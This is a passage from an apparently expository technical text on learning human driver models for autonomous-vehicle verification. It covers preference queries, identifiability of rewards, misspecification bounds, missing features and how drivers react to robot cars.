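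A reward with six weights is useful for verification because an engineer can read it, see that the penalty on closeness is suspiciously small, and ask what would happen if it were half as large. But the driver's predicted behaviour comes from optimising that reward, so a proof about her behaviour has to cover the optimiser as well. A cloned policy outputs the behaviour directly, and a test program can run it millions of times, but its parameters mean nothing individually, so an engineer can't make the driver half as cautious by changing any one of them. The single number in the yield-or-go model is easy to understand and to use, since 30% can go straight into a calculation, but the model ignores everything about the encounter.

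Engineers can also combine the two kinds of model, using a reward model in the planner and a separately trained sequence model as the simulated driver. If both are fitted to the same fifteen minutes of morning traffic, however, neither has been trained on night driving.

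## Fitting a model from stated preferences

Demonstrations cover only what people did in situations that arose. An engineer who wants to know how a driver would choose between two bad outcomes, such as hitting a kerb or braking hard in front of a lorry, could search a large amount of traffic data without finding an example. The engineer can instead use a preference query, in which a person sees two behaviours in the same situation and says which is better.

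Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, argue for such questions on the grounds that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or guide a robot arm with many joints, and just as hard to give a trajectory a numerical score. Sadigh adds in her thesis that drivers can show a car only how they drive, which may not be how they want the car to drive.

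### From an answer to a reward

The usual formula for the answer is the noisily rational model with only two alternatives. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two trajectories, and $R(\xi) = \theta^\top f(\xi)$ as before, then

$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_A)}}{e^{R(\xi_A)} + e^{R(\xi_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top \varphi}}, \qquad \varphi = f(\xi_A) - f(\xi_B)$$

with the rationality coefficient set to 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It is much easier to compute than the likelihood of a demonstration. The partition function, which for continuous driving was an integral over 100 dimensions, now has two terms, and the engineer knows both trajectories exactly. No candidate generator has to fill in what else the person might have done.

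Each answer $a_i$ then updates the probability of every set of weights:

$$P(\theta \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid \theta)$$

Suppose an engineer shows a passenger two clips of the lane change that differ only in how much room the car leaves. The engineer considers two hypotheses. Either she values distance, and the wider gap scores 1 higher for her, or she dislikes it because it slows the trip, and the wider gap scores 1 lower. Both start at 0.50. She picks the wider gap, which has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ if she values distance and 0.27 if she dislikes it. The probability that she values distance becomes

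$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.73}{0.50 \times 0.73 + 0.50 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

If she gives a consistent answer to a second question with the same difference in reward, the probability rises to $0.73^2/(0.73^2 + 0.27^2) \approx 0.88$. Each consistent answer multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, so a third would raise the probability to 0.95. A contrary answer would divide the odds by $e$.

These figures depend on the assumed rationality coefficient. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, two consistent answers would raise the probability only to 0.73. The formula also treats every answer as independent evidence. If the engineer played her the same two clips twice, she would probably give the same answer, but the formula would still raise the probability to 0.88.

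### Choosing questions by volume removal

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and a badly chosen question yields far less. Sadigh and her co-authors therefore have a program construct each question, using a method called volume removal. The program represents its current belief by a large sample of weight vectors, drawn at first evenly from a ball of radius one. After an answer, it multiplies the probability of each vector by the likelihood of that answer. Vectors that fit the answer badly lose most of their probability, and the total lost is the volume removed. The program looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less informative answer:

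$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[1 - P(A \mid \theta)],\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[1 - P(B \mid \theta)]\,\big\}$$

The search covers the starting positions, the other car's actions and the two trajectories to compare, all of which must obey the vehicle dynamics. The program shows the resulting pair, updates the probabilities, draws a new sample and searches again. It plans only one question ahead, but Sadigh shows that with three times as many questions, it removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, ignoring errors from sampling and the search.

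Sadigh tested the method in a driving simulation with five features, using a simulated person whose true weights were known. Sadigh measured accuracy by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the two point the same way. The method did significantly better than using random scenarios, and better than choosing from a fixed set of questions. After 200 questions, the estimated weights were close to the true ones.

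Real people answered only 10 questions each, and their answers adjusted a starting distribution that was the same for everyone. They then rated driving based on their own learned weights against driving based on altered weights, and tended to prefer their own. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the features and the simulator, though 10 answers may also be too few to separate people when everyone starts from the same distribution. The study shows that people can use the method to arrive at driving they like, but not that the method can tell one driver from another.

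### Information gain and easier questions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. In the formula above, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[1 - P(A \mid \theta)]$ is the predicted probability that the person will answer B. The smaller of the two probabilities is largest when both are 50%, so the method favours questions whose answers it can't predict. A choice between two identical clips meets this criterion perfectly, but the answer gives the program no information about the person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search usually stops at another question first.

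Even when the clips differ, they may be too similar for a person to choose between. If a robot might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that splits the range in half could be whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Their remedy is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as a difference between two entropies, where entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $a$ is the answer:

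$$I(\theta; a) = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(a \mid \theta)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, which is high when she finds the clips hard to tell apart. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give with confidence. In the passenger example, the two hypotheses are equally likely and make opposite predictions, so the program assigns each answer a probability of 50% whatever the question.

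| Difference in reward between the clips | Chance that she picks the clip she prefers | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removal rates all three questions equally, while information gain favours the easiest.

Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal", and added a parameter for the smallest difference a person can perceive. At the value they used, a simulated person who valued both clips equally would choose this option 46% of the time. They also gave each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and proved that the program should stop once no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty.

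The researchers compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. The information-gain method learned faster on all four, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially early on. Fifteen volunteers then answered questions about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real single-armed Fetch robot. Each sequence had 15 questions from each method, in random order. Volunteers rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. For driving and tossing, they also saw the final behaviours and preferred those learned from the information-gain questions.

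The evidence that the questions are easier is convincing because it comes from people, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker. Nobody knows a volunteer's true weights, so the researchers could measure alignment only for simulated people, who answered according to the same logistic formula that the program used to interpret their answers. The volunteers also ranked the features first, to encourage consistent answers, and customers may be less consistent. Bıyık and colleagues note that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of how people answer.

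Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, combined comparisons of whole trajectories with questions about individual features. They found in simulation that learning was faster with both than with comparisons alone.

### Combining demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A demonstration gives a rough idea of the whole task but may be clumsy, while comparisons are easy to give but slow to narrow down a large set of possible rewards. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to set a prior over rewards and comparisons to refine it. In simulations and in a study with 15 people and a seven-jointed Fetch arm, this method handled poor demonstrations better than inverse reinforcement learning did and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

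People can also push a robot arm while it moves, to correct part of a trajectory. If the features are known, Bayes' rule combines all three kinds of feedback. With $D$ for demonstrations, $C$ for corrections and $Q$ for answers to preference queries,

$$P(\theta \mid D, C, Q) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(C \mid \theta)\,P(Q \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, wanted a method that works without a list of features. Their reward is a neural network that scores each state, and they train it by turning every kind of feedback into comparisons:

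- For a demonstration, the program makes smoothly distorted copies and trains the network to score the original higher than each copy.
- A corrected segment should score higher than the robot's original segment, and also higher than distorted copies of the correction.
- For an answer to a query, the chosen trajectory should score higher than the rejected one. The program makes no distorted copies here, because the person has said only that one option is better than the other.

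Each comparison adds $-\log P(\text{better one preferred})$ to the loss, with $P$ given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the program minimises the sum. It trains three networks on the same data from different random starting points. When the networks make confident but conflicting predictions about which of two trajectories is better, that pair is a useful one to ask about. An optimiser then computes the trajectory that scores best on the three networks together.

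Mehta and Losey tested the method with 15 people, who taught a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup close to a table, to keep its distance from the user, or to scoop and pour. Each person taught one task with four learning methods and gave each method six inputs. The new method's inputs were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Mehta and Losey measured regret, which is how much worse the final trajectory scores than the ideal one. The new method had lower regret than all three alternatives when the arm had to keep its distance. On the other two tasks it clearly beat two of the alternatives, but it did not clearly beat the third, a version of behaviour cloning in which the person can step in to correct the robot.

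In a separate test, ten simulated people gave 20 demonstrations and corrections to teach a real arm. When the robot had every relevant feature, the network, which uses no features, did no better than two feature-based methods, and it did worse than both at keeping a cup upright. When one feature was missing, the network matched or beat them, and when all were missing, it beat both on every task. These results favour networks when engineers doubt that their feature list is complete, as long as the data contain the missing information.

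Distorted copies of a demonstration resemble the original, so, like the local quadratic method, they can't show whether a driver prefers yielding to going first. In a preference query, a person can compare the two directly.

In experiments on this kind of teaching, the experimenter often tells participants which preference to demonstrate, so the study tests whether the robot can recover an instruction. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, point out that this was the case in key earlier studies, including the one by Palan and colleagues. In their own study, they let people choose how a robot arm should carry an object. After each run, the person guided the arm through a better trajectory, and the program shifted the weights in proportion to the difference in features between that trajectory and the robot's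 plan. People without robotics expertise taught the arm their preferences in a few rounds.

All these methods assume that demonstrations, corrections and answers are evidence about a single reward. This assumption seems reasonable for a robot arm, since the person is teaching it one task throughout. It is false for a driver who tailgates but wants a self-driving car to keep its distance, and a combined estimate may match neither how she drives nor how she wants the car to drive.

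### What people prefer and how they drive

Basu, Yang and colleagues measured this difference in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Fifteen students spent 15 to 20 minutes driving a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode through some of the same tasks as passengers in simulated autonomous cars, which drove in one of four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, or their own.

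Participants didn't know that one of the styles was their own. Some people in a pilot test had recognised their own driving, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jitter in the steering. Participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

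Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own ($p = 0.012$). The difference depended on the task and was significant on only two of the four tasks: a forced lane change with a car approaching fast from behind, and a stop at a traffic light followed by a left turn. On another lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than the car meant to be defensive, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

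The participants did not notice the mismatch. On each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the two styles had a correlation of 0.86. But 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style, and the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

The study had only 15 participants, 12 of them between 18 and 24. The simulator gave no sensation of motion, which may have affected their sense of speed. The main test pooled all four tasks, so its roughly 60 data points come from the same 15 people. Participants could choose among only four styles, so the study doesn't show how they would ideally like to be driven. It is reasonable evidence that how people like to be driven can differ from how they drive, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the difference.

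If people do choose more cautiously than they drive, the error is dangerous for an interaction-aware planner. The driver from the previous section went first in three of her ten encounters with a merging car. Suppose she watches ten pairs of clips and chooses yielding nine times. A model fitted to her answers would predict that she goes first in 10% of encounters, when she does so in 30%. The planner would then merge in front of her more readily than it should. Asking her another hundred questions would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the estimate without correcting the bias.

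The noise in her answers is also a poor guide to the noise in her driving. The rationality coefficient that fits her answers describes how reliably she picks the clip she prefers when she is looking at the screen and has time to think. How reliably she brakes within three quarters of a second while talking to a passenger depends on her reactions, which the queries don't test.

Asking people "which of these would you do?" instead of "which do you prefer?" may not help much, because participants in the study by Basu and colleagues were bad at recognising their own behaviour.

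### When a preference-based reward can still predict people

Stated preferences are a better basis for predicting behaviour when people have time to act on them. Someone who works beside a robot arm and prefers to take parts from the left will probably do so, since nothing in the task forces her to do otherwise. Preferences are least reliable as predictions when people react quickly, divide their attention or act on habits they don't know they have, all of which are common in traffic.

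Stated preferences can also provide a starting point where no recordings exist, for instance before a hospital introduces its first delivery robot. The engineer can give the answers less weight by assigning them a lower rationality coefficient than demonstrations. At a coefficient of 0.25, four consistent answers count as much as one did in the example above. The program then becomes confident more slowly, and later recordings can change its estimate more easily. A lower coefficient doesn't correct bias, however. If everyone overstates how readily they would make way for the robot, the program will still reach the wrong conclusion, but after more answers.

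Sadigh acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from the reward they act on, but considers them a reasonable substitute when comparisons are used to estimate how wrong a fitted model may be. If people's answers are consistently more cautious than their driving, that estimate will be too optimistic about the aggressive drivers who matter most.

An engineer could ask people which of two simulated drivers looks more like real traffic, instead of asking drivers about themselves. The answers would at least be about behaviour rather than wishes, and training on them might remove obvious faults such as cars that drift across lanes. But the raters may also mark down a driver who fails to brake for a merging car, because most drivers they have seen do brake. Training would then make such drivers rarer in the simulator than on the road.

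## Errors that more data does not remove

Some errors in a fitted human model shrink as the engineer collects more data. Sampling noise is one, as the yield-or-go example showed. Errors about rare situations also shrink, but slowly. If drivers look at their phones in one merge out of a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 recorded merges for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such merge.

Other errors stay the same size however much data there is. Several rewards may explain the same behaviour, or the formula linking reward to behaviour may be wrong. The model may lack a feature that people respond to, and people may treat a robot differently from how they treated the human drivers in the recordings.

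### Rewards that fit equally well

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Demonstrations rarely do this, because several changes to a reward function leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, doubling the weights and halving the rationality coefficient gives the same predictions. So does adding the same constant to every trajectory's score, because the constant cancels when the formula divides by $Z$.

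A less obvious change is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less each later step counts. If $\Phi$ is 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, the driver gets a bonus for entering that lane and pays it back on leaving. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

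$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the trajectory is long, the first term on the right vanishes. The total reward of every trajectory from the same starting state then shifts by the same amount, so the driver's choices don't change. But a planner that sums reward over only the next five seconds keeps that term, so two rewards that lead to the same choices over a whole trip can lead to different choices over those five seconds.

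Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined. They assume a finite number of states and actions, known dynamics, a known discount factor and a person who really is noisily rational. Unlimited data then determine the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the person never reaches. More data of the same kind can't remove these ambiguities, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity from shaping remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

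This ambiguity is harmless if the dynamics and the discount factor stay as they were in the data, because Skalse and Abate show that all the remaining rewards then rank every policy in the same order. But a robot with a new manoeuvre changes the dynamics that the driver faces.

### Two rewards and a new manoeuvre

The driver who yielded to a merging car in 7 of 10 encounters went first in the other 3. Suppose the merging driver saw her coming each of those times and dropped back, so there was never a near miss. Reward A is $-0.85$ for going first and has no penalty for near misses, while reward B adds a penalty of $-5$ for a near miss. Both therefore predict that she goes first 30% of the time, and they fit the recordings equally well.

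Now a robot moves across 10 metres ahead of her. It is already at its top speed and has no room to drop back, so there will be a near miss unless she brakes. Under reward A, the chance that she keeps her speed is still 30%. Under reward B, keeping her speed scores $-5.85$, and the chance falls to 0.3%.

A million more recordings of merging drivers who drop back would not distinguish reward A from reward B. A few near misses in the data might not help either. If one merging driver in a thousand failed to drop back, and the other driver couldn't tell in advance which one, reward B would lower the average score for going first by 0.005, but a version of reward A with a weight of $-0.855$ would fit just as well. In practice the engineer chooses between the rewards, as Huang and colleagues did when they set their collision weight by hand.

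Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If the dynamics differ from those in the data in even one state, by any amount, two rewards that fit the data perfectly can disagree about the best behaviour. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. Suppose an engineer fits a reward with discount factor $\gamma_1$ and then uses it with $\gamma_2$. The shaping no longer cancels, and the result is equivalent to using

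$$R(s,a,s') + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

Since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, a difference of 0.001 between the discount factors can outweigh everything in $R$.

Given that argument, one possible remedy is to rule out rewards with a large $\Phi$. A reward built from eight fixed features can vary much less than one that can take any value in any state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by favouring rewards with a sparse or low-rank structure. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation that picks one reward from each set of equivalent ones. These methods give the program a unique reward, but that reward is right for a new manoeuvre only if the true reward has the assumed form.

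*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments will transfer to new settings if those environments differ enough that their transition matrices are linearly independent. For the lane change, that would mean covering merging cars that respond to the driver in different ways, including some that don't drop back.

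### Goals and biases

The results so far assume that the noisily rational formula is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her biases and limitations. If $p$ is her planner, $R$ her reward and $\pi$ her policy, then $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

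Without further assumptions, a person's reward cannot be inferred from their behaviour. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour $\pi$.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward, and they describe three absurd explanations that are close to the minimum:

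- The driver wants nothing and mechanically follows $\pi$.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
- She gets a reward of $-1$ for whatever she happens to do and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs little more information than a description of the behaviour $\pi$, which any explanation must contain. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, the explanation that a driver brakes because she wants to avoid a crash is hardly simpler than the explanation that she wants to crash and fails every time.

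The argument assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's deterministic policy completely, and that the programming language can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human biases would need so much detail. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture.

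They themselves reply that people routinely agree about each other's goals, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. An engineer can build similar assumptions into a model. For example, assuming that drivers don't want to crash rules out the explanation that a driver is trying to crash and repeatedly failing.

One could also try to learn people's biases separately. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that biases sometimes help a robot infer the reward if it is given the correct model of the person's bias. Assuming noisy rationality by default did far more damage to the inference than any difference between the biases. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for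 a small reward because she can't see the larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that she values the two almost equally.

The argument is less of a problem for predicting people, because all the competing explanations produce the same $\pi$ and so agree in every situation that $\pi$ covers. But they can disagree when a designer uses the inferred reward as the robot's own goal, or when a planner uses that reward to predict how a driver will respond to something new.

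### Wrong formulas that do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) determines how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed formula before the inferred reward is wrong. It assumes unlimited data and a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable. The inferred reward meets the paper's lenient standard if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and its strict standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

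| Assumed model | Departures allowed under the lenient standard | Departures allowed under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational, one action at a time | Any, if she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong rationality coefficient |
| Maximum causal entropy, a version of Ziebart's model for random outcomes | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

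None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate note that these results might not hold if the true reward belongs to a restricted set.

The noisily rational model does fairly well by this lenient standard, which suits a robot designed to act well on someone's behalf. But a verifier must also consider the driver's second and third choices, because those are often the ones that cause a crash.

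The strict standard allows a wrong rationality coefficient because the error only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the same, provided that the rescaled weights stay within the learner's limits. The coefficient matters more when there are few demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in simple grid worlds that used each of four rationality levels as both the true and the assumed value. The effect of a wrong value depended on the number of demonstrations, and slightly underestimating the person's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it.

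In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how wrong the inferred reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is at most 1, and is 0 if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. They also proved that if a model's predictions change continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a completely different inferred reward.

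The second result matters less for prediction than it seems to. Suppose one driver goes first 49.9% of the time and another 50.1%. The first slightly prefers to yield and the second slightly prefers to go, so their rewards are opposites and as far apart as this measure allows, but a planner could safely treat the two drivers as identical. The discount and dynamics results are more serious, because engineers have to guess how much a driver cares about the next ten seconds compared with the next two.

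### When a small model error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also began with a negative theorem but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights. They set identifiability aside by assuming that exactly one set of weights best explains the data under the true human model.

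The negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any finite dataset, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the error in the reward inferred for this human is more than half the largest possible error.

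Hong and colleagues construct a human who differs from the assumed model almost only in the probability of the recorded actions. In their example, the data contain a single action. The human behaves exactly as the model predicts unless the true weight is below 0.001, in which case actions in a tiny window around the recorded one become a billion times more likely. The recorded action is therefore overwhelming evidence for a weight below 0.001, but inference based on the assumed model does not detect this. The window can be so narrow that the overall distribution barely changes. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

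The positive theorem excludes them with a condition called strong log-concavity. As the weights vary, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere, for both the assumed model and the real person. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

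where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true weights, $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the assumed and true behaviour, and the average on the right covers the states that the person actually visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the reward error.

This guarantee weakens as $c$ gets smaller. In the yield-or-go model, the curvature at any weight is the chance of going first times the chance of yielding. For a driver who goes first 30% of the time, that is 0.21, so the multiplier $2/c$ is about 10. If the engineer must also allow for weights under which the driver goes first once in a thousand encounters, $c$ can't exceed 0.001 and the multiplier is at least 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for highly predictable drivers, on whom an interaction-aware planner relies most.

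Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated several biases, then trained a policy to imitate ten real players. The reward error fell steadily as they moved the assumed model closer to the imitated behaviour. This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A driving reward has several weights, and an error in one can offset an error in another.

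Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by the distance between weights. Doubling every weight produces a large distance without changing any preference, while two sets of tiny weights with opposite signs are close together but express opposite preferences. They add that most real problems violate the assumption of a unique best reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

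The two groups mainly disagree about which human errors to expect. An engineer who wants a better predictor can reasonably side with Hong and colleagues and keep improving the model. But the bound isn't enough for a proof. Nobody can measure $c$ for a real driver, because it describes how she would behave under rewards she doesn't have. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

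### Missing features

When people respond to something the model has no term for, the fitted model attributes the effect to other features or to noise. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the example of a pedestrian who walks towards a known goal but steps around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't represent. A robot with a fixed, high rationality coefficient keeps predicting that she will walk straight on. In one demonstration, such a confident wrong prediction led to a collision. With a low coefficient, the robot made large detours around her. Bajcsy proposes adjusting the coefficient during operation, which is a form of runtime monitoring.

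The lane change shows why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the driver is looking at the road in 80% of encounters and yields in seven out of eight of those. In the other 20% she is looking at her phone and never yields. Overall, she yields 70% of the time. With more data, a model without a feature for attention will converge on 70%, and its confidence interval will keep narrowing.

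If the driver doesn't yield, the planner might try again a moment later and make a second mistake, calculating the chance of two refusals in a row as $0.3 \times 0.3$, or 9%. But if she is on her phone the first time, she probably still is the second time, so the real chance is $0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/8)^2$, about 21%.

A model can also be wrong about the options a person had. If a driver doesn't brake because she hasn't seen the robot, a model that assumes she could have chosen to brake for it will infer that she is aggressive. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that, in the worst case, the robot mistakes a person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of the true reward. It also shows that some wrong assumptions about the options do much less harm than others.

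*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) includes a more reassuring test. Five features determined two players' choices in a simple game, and the program had only four of them. The error in its weights fell with more data, but the test measured that error against the best weights possible with four features, so it doesn't show that the fifth was unimportant. The predicted behaviour also got closer to the true behaviour, though a falling error can still level off well above zero.

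### How people treat a robot

Most traffic recordings show people driving among other people. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving-simulator test of whether a driver's behaviour depends on how an autonomous car behaves. The study fitted each driver's acceleration as a linear function of both vehicles' states. The responses differed significantly depending on whether the autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or reacted to the driver.

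Evidence from real roads points the same way but is less clear. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reports a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated vehicles than around human drivers. It also reports that the rewards inferred for drivers differed depending on whether they followed an automated vehicle or a person. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites several similar findings on headways, along with a critique of them. Automated vehicles collected some of the data, which may have biased it. The drivers who followed them may also have differed from those who followed people, and automated vehicles themselves drive differently. The direction of the effect is plausible, but it would not be plausible to correct for it with a single factor.

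Even perfect recordings of human driving could not show how other drivers would respond to a robot that acts differently, because people choose when to merge. Suppose 60% of drivers would brake for a car that cuts in, and human drivers can tell which ones and merge only in front of them. In the recordings, drivers therefore brake after every merge, but only 60% would brake for a robot that merges at random. No fitting method can recover the 60% figure from the recordings, because they contain no merges in front of the other 40%.

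*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) formalises this problem for games with a leader and a follower, which have the same structure as the interaction-aware planner. Data from one fixed pair of policies generally can't reveal the follower's exact reward, so the paper aims for a reward that approximately preserves the follower's best responses. Learning how drivers respond to a more assertive robot requires observing them with one, at least in a simulator or on a test track.

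People also change their behaviour as they learn how a robot acts. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic argument by Millard-Ball that if an autonomous car always yields, other road users do best to take the gap every time. A US National Science Foundation award description on Grantome gives the example of drivers who repeatedly see an autonomous car stuck at an intersection and start to steer around it. Both are predictions rather than measurements, but they describe a real weakness in the methods. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work that learns a person's biases along with her reward assumes that her policy stays fixed. More data from a robot's first month on the road would describe that month more precisely, but drivers may behave differently a year later.

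### What each error means for a verifier

A verifier can account for sampling noise by checking that the system meets its specification for every parameter value in a confidence range. For the yield-or-go driver after 100 encounters, that means checking every probability between 22% and 40% that the driver goes first.

When the reward is unidentifiable, the engineer needs a different set, one that contains all the rewards that fit the data equally well. If the lane change is safe under both reward A and reward B, it doesn't matter which is true. If it is safe only under B, the proof depends on somebody's choice of near-miss weight, which the engineer should list among the assumptions.

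Neither set is sure to cover the true behaviour if the model is missing a feature or uses the wrong formula for rationality, because there may be no parameter value that produces that behaviour. The verifier then needs an error bound on the behaviour itself, such as "she begins to brake within 1.5 seconds" or "her real chance of braking is within 20 percentage points of the prediction". Such a bound holds or fails regardless of what she wants or how rational she is, so it also avoids the problem of separating goals from biases. The number in the bound has to come from comparing the model with real people, because none of the theorems supplies it.

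A measured bound on people's responses to a robot applies only to the version of the robot they were reacting to. If a software update makes a self-driving car merge more boldly, a proof based on drivers' old responses no longer covers it, even if the drivers haven't changed. Margins that conformal prediction computes from past errors have the same weakness. Engineers therefore have to record the software version and period the human data came from, and measure the responses again when either is out of date.

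## Checking the fitted model against real behaviour

The cheapest way to measure a human model's error is to compare its behaviour with recordings of natural traffic. An engineer can do this before any planner relies on the model. Siebinga and colleagues argue for making this comparison before the planner is put in a real car, because even a controlled road test could become unsafe. A realistic driving simulator avoids that danger, but it is expensive and slow to use, and people may behave differently in it than on the road.

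### Manoeuvres first, then margins

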